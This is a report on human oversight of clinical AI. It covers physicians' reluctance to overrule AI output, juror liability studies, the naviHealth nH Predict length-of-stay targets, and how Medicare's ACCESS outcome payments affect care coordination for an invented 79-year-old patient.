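Wachter's remaining disagreement is about what else physicians do. He compares them to a doorman whose hotel replaces him with an automatic door and then misses the other things he did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doormen don't kill people by mistake, whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year in the United States. Both points can be true, since a patient may want a physician's company and explanation without wanting the physician to change the AI's diagnosis.

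### Where review helps, and where it slows or worsens care

Review helps most when the physician has information that the AI lacks. In the earlier example, software proposes a higher blood pressure dose for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a hidden reason to stay on their current one. A physician who can read their chats might block 60 of the 100 bad increases and mistakenly block 3% of the 900 good ones, or 27. The number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 67. A physician who sees only the readings and the drug lists cannot tell the two groups apart. If that physician blocks 3% of all the proposals, 3 bad increases and 27 good ones are stopped, and the number of wrong decisions rises to 124, even though there is a human in the loop here too. A wrongly delayed increase is usually easier to put right than a broken hip, so counting all errors equally probably understates the value of the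 first physician's review.

Checking an AI-drafted note is useful if the physician does it soon after the visit. The physician was in the room and can correct a draft that says the patient is on dialysis when it was the patient's husband. Review is also more useful when software is new to a clinic, because nobody yet knows how often it makes mistakes with that clinic's patients.

Review adds least when the physician looks at the same image or facts as a more accurate AI. The radiologists' experiment suggests that such cases should go to either the physician or the AI, not both. Review can do harm if it delays urgent treatment, as for sepsis or stroke. Where there are few specialists, requiring one to confirm every result can leave patients with no examination. Price argues that AI may be most valuable in those places, and gives automated eye screening for diabetes as an example.

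Working with an AI can also make visits longer. In the Spanish simulation, consultations with the assistant lasted 10.7% longer. Over a day of twenty 15-minute appointments, that would add 32 minutes, so the doctor could see about two fewer patients. In Kenya, the median visit lasted 11 minutes both with and without the tool.

Patients have reasons other than accuracy for wanting a physician involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. Price notes that patients may want someone who puts their interests ahead of the system's average performance, or may see a decision by a machine as an affront to their dignity. A physician can meet those wishes by explaining a result and asking what the patient wants, even when changing the AI's answer would be a mistake.

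## What makes physicians reluctant to overrule an AI

A physician who suspects that an AI is wrong may still not overrule it, because an override takes time, needs explaining and may bring legal or financial trouble. Physicians miss other errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own check would have shown it to be wrong.

A simple decision rule shows how much these personal costs can matter. Let p be the chance, in the physician's judgement, that the AI is wrong. Suppose that accepting a wrong output and overruling a right one each cost 10, and that overruling costs the physician a further 4, whoever turns out to be right:

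expected cost of accepting = 10p

expected cost of overruling = 10(1 − p) + 4

Overruling does less total harm on average only when 20p is more than 14, so p must exceed 70%. Without the extra 4 for harm to the physician, p would only have to exceed 50%. At 60%, accepting the output harms the patient more on average than overruling it (6 against 4), but a physician who counts the personal harm will still accept it.

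More generally, the threshold is 50% plus the physician's personal loss from overruling divided by twice the loss from an error. If an error causes a loss of 100, the threshold is 52%, so a personal loss of 4 hardly matters when a life is obviously at stake. If an error causes a loss of 5, the threshold is 90%. Physicians are therefore likely to be most reluctant to overrule an AI on small, routine decisions, which are also the decisions clinics most readily hand to software.

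The two errors are seldom equally bad. For the 78-year-old woman who fell, suppose that wrongly increasing the dose does 10 units of harm, and that wrongly leaving it alone does only 2, because her physician can raise it next month. A physician considering only her interests should stop the increase if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 2/12, or 17%. With the extra 4, the threshold rises to 6/12, or 50%. A physician who thinks the increase has a one in three chance of being wrong would then allow it.

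### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested the legal risk with more than 1,300 members of the public, who acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, which caused irreversible damage. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The samples were 652 and 682 people, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about the AI and published the results in NEJM AI in 2025:

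| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use any | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the problem, and a stated share of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged a radiologist who missed a problem considerably more harshly if an AI had found it than if no AI had been used. If the AI had missed it too, they were only slightly more lenient, if at all, than without an AI. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case, but in the cancer case the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

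Participants in the study reacted individually to a written summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue about the case before deciding. The AI was also right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist, so the study doesn't show how jurors treat a doctor who correctly overrules an AI. Usually nobody sues in that case, so the legal cost, unlike the fixed cost of 4 in the decision rule, falls on the physician only if the AI was right. It would have to be about 13 to raise the threshold to 70%.

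A doctor can also face a lawsuit for trusting an AI that was wrong. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Robert Wachter recalls the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to blame a physician for trusting an AI that had been right the last 20 times. Jurors may be more forgiving of that trust. *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an earlier experiment in which a physician chose a chemotherapy dose. Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the AI's advice, particularly when it recommended standard care, even if the advice was wrong and the patient was harmed.

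Physicians worry about liability. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82.5% of 498 surveyed German physicians named liability for errors as a concern about AI. About two thirds thought physicians should be responsible for wrong treatment decisions involving AI, and about half thought manufacturers should be (they could choose more than one answer). Most respondents were radiologists, and they answered in 2021 and early 2022, before language models reached many clinics. The survey doesn't show whether worry about liability makes physicians reluctant to overrule an AI, since it might instead make them trust AI less.

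Radiologists can reduce the legal risk of overruling an AI by reading each scan twice, once before and once after seeing the AI's result. In a second experiment by Bernstein's group, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan only once and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that a clinic can therefore influence how jurors see a radiologist by how it designs its workflow. But the second reading adds time and work to every scan.

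Radiologists can also avoid choosing between their own opinion and the AI's by ordering another scan. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. Sometimes the patient needs the extra scan, so a rise in scans alone wouldn't prove that doctors were protecting themselves.

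### Proposals to shield doctors

In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that divides liability for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. The association also criticized indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who covers the cost of a legal claim (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product harms a patient even though the physician used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association wants to hold manufacturers and vendors responsible, along with hospitals and insurers that require the use of a particular product. It also wants vendors to be required to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

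There is a good case for moving some of the liability away from physicians. The association points out that an AI may base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may have no way to check. Vendors can also leave liability with doctors by contract. In an Alabama case about a death after heart screening, the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC (2026) that he expects AI companies to become better able to protect themselves from liability.

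But protecting physicians from lawsuits when they use AI "as intended" could make them more reluctant to overrule it. Suppose either kind of error leads to a lawsuit, which adds 4 to the physician's loss of 10. The two legal risks cancel out, so the physician still overrules the AI when the probability that it is wrong, p, exceeds 50%. If a new law removes the legal risk of accepting a wrong output but leaves the risk of overruling a right one, the physician overrules only when 10p is more than 14(1 − p), so p must exceed 58%. A law could avoid this by also protecting physicians who record a reasonable clinical ground for departing from the AI. The disclosure requirement should help too, since jurors in the brain bleed case were much more lenient once they knew about false alarms.

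Economists have not settled on one best liability rule. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, derives conditions under which the best rule is no liability, negligence, a safe harbour or another rule. The choice depends largely on what can be learned from the record of a case, and Chan warns that developers can design that record. For example, software that logs every warning a physician dismissed, but not how often its warnings are false, would produce good evidence against the physician and little against the developer.

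### A target built from the algorithm's own prediction

The best-documented case of managers discouraging employees from departing from an algorithm comes from health insurance. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, managed nursing home care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. Its software, nH Predict, compared each patient with six million others and estimated how many days of care the patient would need. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the company for the news outlet STAT, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

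The documents set a target for case managers, the staff who assembled a patient's records, ran the algorithm and decided whether to press for more care. In 2022 they had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm had predicted, and in 2023 the target became less than 1%. naviHealth calculated it across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with 100 predicted days among them could stay 101 days in total.

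One case manager whom Ross and Herman interviewed had 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days and the 1% allowance would be about 4.6 days. One patient's extra week would exceed that allowance unless others left early. The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient who relapsed on day five could apparently give the case manager 12 days to spare.

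As far as the published documents show, the target did not formally bind the physician reviewers, who made the final decision to continue or stop payment. But case managers decided which extensions to request, so a target that discouraged requests could mean that a physician never received one for a patient. When case managers did argue for more care, the physicians reportedly often deferred to the algorithm. After staff complained about one physician who kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor told them that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

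UnitedHealth denies that it used the tool to deny care or rewarded employees for doing so. It said that medical directors decided coverage by Medicare's criteria, and that length of stay was one of several measures of an employee's performance. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said that the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. Some former staff thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it. Unnecessarily long stays were also a real problem, because nursing homes had sometimes kept patients so they could bill for more days.

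In ACCESS, a physician who departs from the software can still meet the target if the patient's blood pressure falls some other way. But naviHealth measured case managers on their agreement with the algorithm, so one who obtained a longer stay for a patient moved further from the target, however well the patient did afterwards.

The families of two patients who died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They argue that the company used the nH Predict algorithm to deny care, although its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide. A federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, including medical directors (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, 2026). Those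 records could show whether similar targets applied to physicians. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the algorithm in 2019.

As of September 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota had not decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected members and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may change, because on 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and told both sides to propose new deadlines.

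*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) traces the 90% error rate often cited in news reports about the algorithm to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversals suggest that something was wrong, but people probably appeal when they have a strong case, so this is weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials.

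### Workload and quality scores

Accepting an AI's output is usually quicker than overruling it. Suppose a physician has two hours to review 60 proposed dose changes. Accepting one takes a minute, and overruling one takes ten because the physician calls the patient and writes a note. Accepting all 60 would take an hour, and each override adds nine minutes, so the physician has time for six. A seventh would make the physician late for the next clinic, even if the seventh patient needs the override more than the first six did.

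No published study seems to have tested this effect directly by giving some physicians a heavier workload than others and comparing how often they accepted wrong AI output in ordinary practice. The naviHealth case manager who had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, told Ross and Herman that it was impossible to process everything correctly, but that is one person's account and it concerns insurance reviews.

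With older, rule-based alerts, however, an overload made clinicians reject more of the computer's advice. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in the United States and found that they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. Their workload was not associated with how often they accepted alerts.

This fits the decision rule if the rule also counts the effort each choice takes. A clinician can dismiss a pop-up reminder with one click, whereas following it means ordering a test or changing a prescription. When software has already prepared an order for a higher dose, signing it is easier than changing it. Busy physicians may well do whatever takes less effort, and so ignore too many reminders and approve too many prepared orders.

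There is just as little evidence on quality scores. Family doctors in Britain changed their practice when the Quality and Outcomes Framework paid them to, so a score could plausibly discourage overrides too. But nobody appears to have tested whether physicians with a bonus for controlled blood pressure approve more of an AI's wrong dose increases than physicians on a plain salary. The effect would also depend on who bears the financial loss. In ACCESS the organisation bears it, so a salaried physician may not notice the loss unless managers pass on the pressure.

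### When reluctance helps patients

Many overrides are mistakes, and preventing them helps patients. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers often departed from the AI's advice and were usually wrong. Older studies of medication alerts found a more even mix of right and wrong overrides. Nanji and colleagues (2018) examined three years of alerts at a large American hospital, where prescribers overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. They judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but only 2% when the alert advised changing a drug because of poor kidney function.

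Mistaken overrides can also cause harm. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overridden medication alerts in intensive care and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The alerts were based on fixed rules and included many false alarms, so these proportions may not apply to modern AI. If the AI is more accurate, the physician will probably be wrong in a larger share of disagreements.

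Some reluctance can correct for overconfidence. Suppose a physician thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong, but the true chance is 40%. She will mistakenly overrule the AI if her threshold for doing so is 50%, but not if it is 70%.

Making an override take a small amount of effort can be useful if physicians know when they are likely to be right, because they will then give up the overrides most likely to be mistaken. Suppose a physician disagrees with the AI in 100 cases, and the AI is wrong in 40 of them. Overruling it every time leaves 60 errors, and accepting it every time leaves 40. If the effort leads the physician to overrule only the 40 cases he or she feels surest about, and the AI is wrong in 30 of those, the physician overrules ten right outputs and accepts ten wrong ones, which leaves 20 errors. If the physician's confidence is unrelated to whether the AI is wrong,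 the AI is wrong in only 16 of those 40 cases, and 48 errors remain.

But the personal consequences of overruling an AI are sometimes worse when the patient needs more care. At naviHealth, longer extensions took case managers further from their target, so they were under the most pressure when patients needed the most extra care. A quality target puts more pressure on a physician whose organisation is just short of the threshold, whatever the patient needs. These pressures may prevent some bad overrides, but they don't depend on whether the override is bad, as a physician's own doubts might.

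### Why an override rate cannot show whether oversight works

Hospitals can easily count overrides, but the rate alone doesn't show whether physicians are reviewing recommendations carefully or rubber-stamping them. In a study of alerts in outpatient care, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode alerts about kidney function and allergies at nearly the same rate (78% and 77%). The researchers judged 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides.

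The same can happen with an AI. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and physicians in both clinics override 50, so both have an override rate of 5%. In the first clinic, 45 of the overrides correct errors and five replace right outputs with wrong ones. Physicians also miss five errors, so review reduces the total from 50 to 10. In the second clinic, five overrides correct errors and 45 replace right outputs with wrong ones. Physicians there miss 45 errors, so review raises the total from 50 to 90.

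A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If overrides fall from 8% to 3% after a software update, the AI may have improved, or physicians may have stopped checking its recommendations. Making overrides harder or setting a target like naviHealth's would also lower the rate, regardless of how good the AI was.

To tell these explanations apart, someone has to judge the cases, including those where physicians accepted the AI's output, preferably without knowing what the AI recommended. Override records can help a clinic learn where its software fails, but they leave out every error that a physician noticed and let pass. If the physician approves the higher dose for the woman who fell, her case counts as agreement.

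## How outcome payment affects care coordination

Care coordination means sharing information and responsibility among everyone who treats a patient. An outcome contract like those in ACCESS covers one group of conditions, so other clinicians still treat the patient's other problems.

Frank is an invented patient of 79 with diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic back pain. He has had the same family physician for years, and in the spring he told her he had fallen twice. On 6 July 2026, the day after ACCESS began, he signs up with two technology companies he found online. One manages his diabetes and blood pressure for $420 in the first year, and the other treats his back through an app for $180.

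Neither company has to ask Frank's physician whether Frank should join. CMS lets a company confirm a patient's condition through its own assessment. This matters for Frank because the back-pain track excludes people at high risk of falling. His physician knows about his falls, but Frank doesn't mention them to the company, and it enrols him.

### Why the contracts divide his care

Frank's blood pressure and weight targets are the same as in the early track. He must also meet a cholesterol target, and his HbA1c must end below 7.5% or fall by one percentage point. Suppose the company is just short of the 50% threshold, where each extra success adds $672, twice Medicare's full payment for one patient. If a second blood pressure drug raises Frank's chance of meeting every target from 40% to 60%, prescribing it is worth about $134 to the company.

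Suppose the drug also adds one percentage point to his chance of breaking a hip, and a broken hip costs Medicare $40,000. The expected cost is $400, and the company pays none of it. The back-pain company could lose money too, since a fall can undo months of exercise.

The diabetes company also earns nothing extra for preventing strokes, so the contract can lead it to do too little as well as too much. An accountable care organisation, a group of doctors and hospitals responsible for the total cost of its patients' care, would have a financial reason to consider both the stroke and the hip.

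Frank's own family practice could take the diabetes contract, but it would probably lose money. Under CMS's fee-for-service exclusion, an ACCESS organisation cannot bill Medicare's ordinary fees for a patient while it is treating him under the model. The exclusion also covers affiliates, including any organisation in which the ACCESS organisation owns 5% or more. If Frank usually sees his physician four times a year and each visit brings in a hypothetical $130, the practice would give up $520 to earn at most $420. It would also have to treat his chest infections without payment.

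CMS reasonably wants to avoid paying twice for the same care, but the exclusion makes it more likely that the organisation managing Frank's diabetes will provide none of his other care.

According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, ACCESS payments will probably not affect accountable care organisations' cost calculations in 2026 and 2027, but will count from 2028. An organisation's costs could then include payments to a company that a patient signed up with without asking any of the organisation's doctors. CMS will also include the payments in the spending benchmark, which should offset some of the added cost.

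### What the family physician learns, and when

Each company must ask Frank to name his primary care physician and anyone who referred him or treats the condition in question. It also needs his consent before sending them anything. If he declines or cannot name a physician, the company has met its obligation.

If he agrees, the company must make a reasonable effort to find a secure address, for example by checking a directory of providers. If it finds none, it can also meet the requirement by recording that. CMS's *Meeting ACCESS’ Health IT and Interoperability Requirements* (2026) allows secure messages and electronic faxes, but posting the update on the company's own portal usually doesn't count.

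CMS requires an update at three points:

- within 10 days after the company submits all the patient's starting values
- within 10 days after it passes the patient to another clinician or care setting because he needs more than it can provide
- within 30 days after the end of the 12 months

CMS originally wanted the first update within 10 days of the start of care. Because a company has 60 days to submit the starting values, the update can now arrive as late as 70 days after enrolment.

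On 14 October, in Frank's fourth month, the diabetes company's software proposes a second blood pressure drug, and a prescriber at the company approves it. A week later, Frank feels dizzy when he stands up, and he reports this in the app.

| Date | What happens | What the companies must send Frank's physician |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2026 | Frank enrols with both companies | Nothing yet |
| By 4 September | The companies submit his starting values to CMS | Nothing yet |
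| By 14 September | The first updates fall due | Care plans, starting values, targets and medicines |
| 14 October | The diabetes company adds a drug | Nothing |
| 21 October | Frank reports dizziness | Nothing, unless the company passes him to another clinician |
| 6 July 2027 | His year ends | Nothing yet |
| By 5 August 2027 | The final updates fall due | Results, medicines and recommendations |

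If the diabetes company deals with the dizziness itself, it can wait more than nine months before telling her. Meanwhile, it sends his blood pressure to CMS every quarter but doesn't have to send it to her.

She may well find out sooner from Frank. But he might not connect the dizziness with the new drug, and her own list of his medicines won't include the drug unless somebody adds it.

The two companies don't have to inform each other either, unless one is among the clinicians the other must identify. The back-pain company can ask CMS for Frank's insurance claims, which include prescriptions, and might notice the new drug. The claims won't show that he is dizzy, so the app may keep assigning him standing exercises.

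A health information exchange, a network through which providers can look up one another's records, should close part of this gap. Every ACCESS organisation must connect to one, or to a similar network, by 6 July 2027. Other clinicians will then be able to see a patient's starting and latest values and the medicines the company manages. Frank's year ends on the day of the deadline. Even if the company connected in October, his physician would need a reason to look. She might see a new drug and a systolic pressure of 124 and take them as good news, because CMS does not require the company to share symptoms through the network.

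CMS kept the number of compulsory updates small out of a sensible concern that doctors would start to ignore them. But the rules don't require telling a doctor that a patient prone to falls has started a new blood pressure drug, which is more urgent than the compulsory summary of the patient's year.

CMS also overstates the updates. Its page *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians* promises notification "if clinical needs change or care is transitioned", but the binding rule requires it only when care is transitioned. A physician who relied on that page could take nine months without notification to mean that nothing had changed.

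CMS's *ACCESS Model Care Update Template* includes a sample that resembles Frank's case. A fictional 71-year-old man, enrolled for back pain and depression, falls at home. His physician learns of the fall about three weeks later, when the company refers the patient to a physical therapist. The company writes that no action is needed, then asks the physician to consider further tests or medicines.

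The September update is therefore the physician's best chance to protect Frank. It shows her that the diabetes company is aiming for a lower blood pressure in a man she knows has fallen twice. If she writes back, the company will have her warning a month before its software proposes the second drug. The template gives her a contact who can answer questions, though CMS's coordination rules don't require the company to follow her advice.

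### What the $30 fee pays for

Medicare pays Frank's physician for reading an update if she also does something to coordinate his care, such as adjusting his medicines, calling the company, or recording why she disagrees with its plan. The work must take at least five minutes in total. CMS's *ACCESS Co-Management Payment (CMP) Billing Guidance* sets the fee at $30, plus $10 on the first payment if she helped him enrol or set up the device. Frank pays nothing, and his physician doesn't have to join ACCESS.

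The actual amount varies by location. *ACCESS Model HCPCS Code Allowed Amounts*, from the Medicare claims contractor CGS Medicare, lists $28.35 in Kentucky and $28.80 in Ohio.

CMS first planned to allow one payment every four months in each track. It now allows three in 12 months, so a physician can bill for an urgent update soon after an ordinary one. Frank is in two tracks, so his physician could earn up to $180 a year, plus the set-up payments. But she needs to have received an update for each claim, and a year without a transfer produces only two required updates per track, so she is more likely to earn $120.

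If her time costs $150 an hour, $30 pays for 12 minutes. That should be enough to read a one-page update and correct a medicine list, but probably not to reach the right clinician at the company, discuss the falls and call Frank.

If Frank tells her about the dizziness himself in October, she can bill for an office visit as usual. She cannot also claim the co-management fee for contacting the company, because that requires an update from the company.

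### The penalty for outside services

CMS can reduce a company's payment when too many of its patients get similar services elsewhere. It counts the patients who received none of the services on a list, and compares their share with a threshold of 90%:

share of full payment = share of patients with no listed outside service / 90%, with a minimum of 75% and a maximum of 100%

If 80% of patients received no listed service, the company earns 80/90, or 89%, of the full payment. The penalty reaches its limit of 25% when the share falls to 67.5%.

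CMS applies only the larger of two penalties, one for outside services and one for poor outcomes. A company in which 40% of patients met their targets already loses 20% for poor outcomes. The penalty for outside services costs it nothing more unless that penalty also exceeds 20%, which happens when the share of patients without listed services falls below 72% (0.8 × 90%).

| Patients who met all their targets | Loss for outcomes | Outside services reduce payment further when the share without them is below |
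|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | none | 90% |
| 45% | 10% | 81% |
| 40% | 20% | 72% |
| 37.5% or less | 25% or more | never |

The penalty therefore puts the most pressure on successful companies. For a company with 100 patients in Frank's diabetes track, Medicare's full payment is $336 per patient, or $33,600 in total. The company loses nothing for the first ten patients who use a listed service. Each one after that costs it a ninetieth of the total until the penalty reaches its limit. That is about $373 per patient, more than Medicare pays the company for a full year of Frank's care.

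Without a penalty like this, Medicare could pay one company to manage Frank's blood pressure and another to set up the same monitoring at home. CMS kept the list fairly narrow, covering mostly the start of a new service for the same condition, such as diabetes training, a first session with a dietitian or the setup of remote monitoring. Ordinary office visits are not on it, so Frank can see his physician or a cardiologist about the dizziness without costing the company anything.

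However, some listed services, such as 24-hour blood pressure monitoring, are useful second opinions. If Frank's physician doubts the company's readings and orders this test for his high blood pressure, Frank counts towards the penalty, even though the test would independently check the number that determines whether the company gets paid.

In the back-pain track, the list includes an evaluation by a physical or occupational therapist. If Frank falls again and a therapist evaluates him, that would count against the back-pain company if the main diagnosis on the bill is back pain, but apparently not if it is repeated falls. In CMS's own sample, the company was right to send the man to a therapist, but that evaluation would also count against it if the therapist billed for his back.

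A company cannot stop Frank from going elsewhere, and Medicare will still pay the other provider, but the company can suggest that he try another month of exercises first. The rules on updates add to the temptation to keep him, because the company must write to his physician if it sends him to someone else but not if it keeps treating him. The 10% allowance weakens this temptation for companies well above the threshold. A company near the threshold loses as much money from a useful referral as from a wasteful duplicate.

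At least one vendor sees the physician's fee as a way to reduce outside care. *Operationalizing the Access Model*, a blog post by the vendor, recommends that companies encourage physicians to bill the fee because it gives them a reason to keep care "within the participant’s ecosystem". One vendor's advice is weak evidence of how most companies behave, but a physician encouraged to bill the fee should know that the company may benefit if she doesn't order a second test.

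### What physicians' organisations objected

The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) cautiously supported ACCESS when CMS announced it. AAFP vice president David Tully said in *CMS announces tech-driven alternative payment model* (2025) that the model's goals matched the academy's principles, but patients needed to keep strong relationships with their usual source of primary care. The academy planned to ask CMS how it would avoid fragmenting care, and whether family physicians would have to work with vendors they hadn't chosen.

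In its letter to CMS the following month, AAFP (2026) objected that patients could enrol without their physician's knowledge, and wanted companies to verify diagnoses and eligibility with the physician. It warned of misdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment, and called for timely two-way communication.

Abe Sutton of CMS answered similar concerns when John Whyte interviewed him on *ACCESS*, an American Medical Association podcast. Sutton said that companies would have to share their data with the patient's doctor, because otherwise they would not be "setting up their patients for optimal success". He described a system that sends readings from a home blood pressure cuff to the patient's cardiologist or primary care physician, with an alert if something looks serious. He also expected public results to help physicians decide where to send patients.

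CMS told physicians in June that the model lets them remain "the central coordinator of care". CMS's *Primary Care Practitioner (PCP) and Referring Clinician Webinar* (2026) presents the updates as a way to reduce fragmentation and encourages physicians to arrange more frequent data sharing with companies.

These replies only partly meet the objections. The physician gets an address to write to and is paid for using it, which is some progress towards two-way communication. But patients can still enrol without her knowledge, and the alert in Sutton's example is optional unless the company transfers the patient. The AAFP now tells its members that companies are encouraged, but not required, to send more than the compulsory updates.

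CMS lists the academy, the American Medical Association and the National Association of ACOs (accountable care organisations) among the groups that support its efforts to expand technology-supported care. A group can support that aim and still want stricter rules, as the academy does in its letter.

CMS could have required a physician's approval before enrolment, but this would have shut out people who have no regular doctor or cannot get an appointment for months. Telling the physician on the day a patient enrols, and again when the company changes an important drug, would be a much smaller barrier to care and would address most of what could go wrong for Frank.

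### What happens to patients whose care is scattered

Researchers have often linked fragmented care to worse results. Frandsen and colleagues (2015) studied about 500,000 commercially insured Americans with chronic illnesses and grouped them by how fragmented care was among their primary care doctor's patients. In the most fragmented quarter, 9.1% had a preventable hospital stay and average yearly spending was $10,396, compared with 7.1% and $5,854 in the least fragmented quarter.

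Hussey and colleagues (2014) used a continuity index to study Medicare patients with heart failure, lung disease or diabetes. The index runs from 0, when a patient never sees the same clinician twice, to 1, when every visit is with the same one:

continuity = (sum of squared visits to each clinician − total visits) / (total visits × (total visits − 1))

If Frank makes eight visits a year, all to his physician, he scores 1. If he sees her four times and a clinician at each company twice, he scores

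(16 + 4 + 4 − 8) / (8 × 7) = 0.29

Among the patients with diabetes, each 0.1 increase in the index was associated with about 5% lower odds of a hospital stay. The index measures how many clinicians Frank sees and how often, so his score would be the same whether the three speak every week or have never heard of one another. His risk therefore does not necessarily rise steeply.

Sicker people also need more doctors, so illness explains some of these differences. Wasson and colleagues (1984) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 776 men aged 55 or over at a veterans' clinic to see either the same clinician each time or different ones. Over 18 months, emergency hospital admissions were about half as common with the same clinician (20% against 39%). This is good evidence that continuity itself can help, although the men all used a single clinic and none was monitored daily by an app.

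Drugs are the most obvious danger for Frank. Green, Hawley and Rask (2007) surveyed 405 older outpatients and found that each additional prescriber raised the odds of a reported adverse drug event by 29%. The finding relies on patients' own reports, but it is plausible because each new prescriber may not know what the others have ordered.

### Remote care with and without the family doctor

In 2005, Medicare began paying eight outside companies to manage chronic illness through a programme called Medicare Health Support. The companies coached people with diabetes or heart failure, mostly by telephone and largely apart from their doctors, and had to repay fees if they didn't save Medicare enough. McCall and Cromwell (2011) compared about 163,000 people who were offered the service with 79,000 who were not. The service did not reduce hospital admissions or emergency visits, and its fees exceeded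 any savings. Quality measures improved in only 14 of 40 comparisons.

Remote blood pressure care has done better when it was closely coordinated with the patient's clinic. Margolis and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 450 people at 16 primary care clinics in Minnesota to usual care or to home monitoring with a pharmacist, who adjusted their drugs by telephone and reported to the family doctor through a shared record. After a year, 71% of the monitored patients had controlled blood pressure, compared with 53% of those in usual care. In a British trial of 1,182 people, McManus and colleagues (2018) had family doctors adjust treatment using patients' home readings. Systolic pressure ended about 4 mm Hg lower than with usual care.

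Something other than better integration may explain the difference. The telephone companies had to prevent hospital stays, which is much harder than lowering blood pressure, and they had neither connected cuffs nor modern software. A trial that gave two groups the same remote service and linked only one of them to the family doctor would settle the question, but no one seems to have run one.

Integration also doesn't guarantee success in people as old as Frank. Takahashi and colleagues (2012) gave home monitors to half of 205 primary care patients with several health problems, whose average age was 80. Nurses working with the patients' own doctors followed the readings. Over the next year, 64% of the monitored patients went to hospital or an emergency department, compared with 57% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fifteen monitored patients died, compared with four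 of the others. Nobody has explained this difference, and in a trial this small it may also be due to chance. But the patients in the two successful blood pressure trials were mostly in their sixties, so those trials offer limited reassurance about Frank, who is 79 and falls.

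## What outcome data can and cannot show about a clinical AI

If software has managed blood pressure well in tens of thousands of patients, physicians might be able to stop checking many of its decisions. In November 2026, CMS published a roadmap for clinical AI in which software would gain autonomy as the evidence for it accumulates, and CMS would pay for results.

### The case for reviewing less when results are good

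*Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that CMS wants clinical AI to meet a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness, which would not require it to be free of mistakes. CMS acknowledges that AI can make up facts and that algorithms can be biased, but would weigh these risks against "the delayed access, inconsistent quality, and avoidable errors of the status quo". It would start with lower-risk uses and would not require anyone to adopt AI. CMS also proposes outcome payments for AI-enabled prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, and wants to extend ACCESS to primary care.

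*Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), uses high blood pressure to illustrate how clinical AI could gain autonomy in stages. At the lowest level, without AI, patients write down their own readings and bring them to a visit, where a clinician decides about their medicines. At the next level, AI assists. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, has given much of the routine work to algorithm-driven care pathways and to staff without a clinical licence, with pharmacists overseeing them. The programme showed promise but was hard to expand, partly because it had no lasting source of payment.

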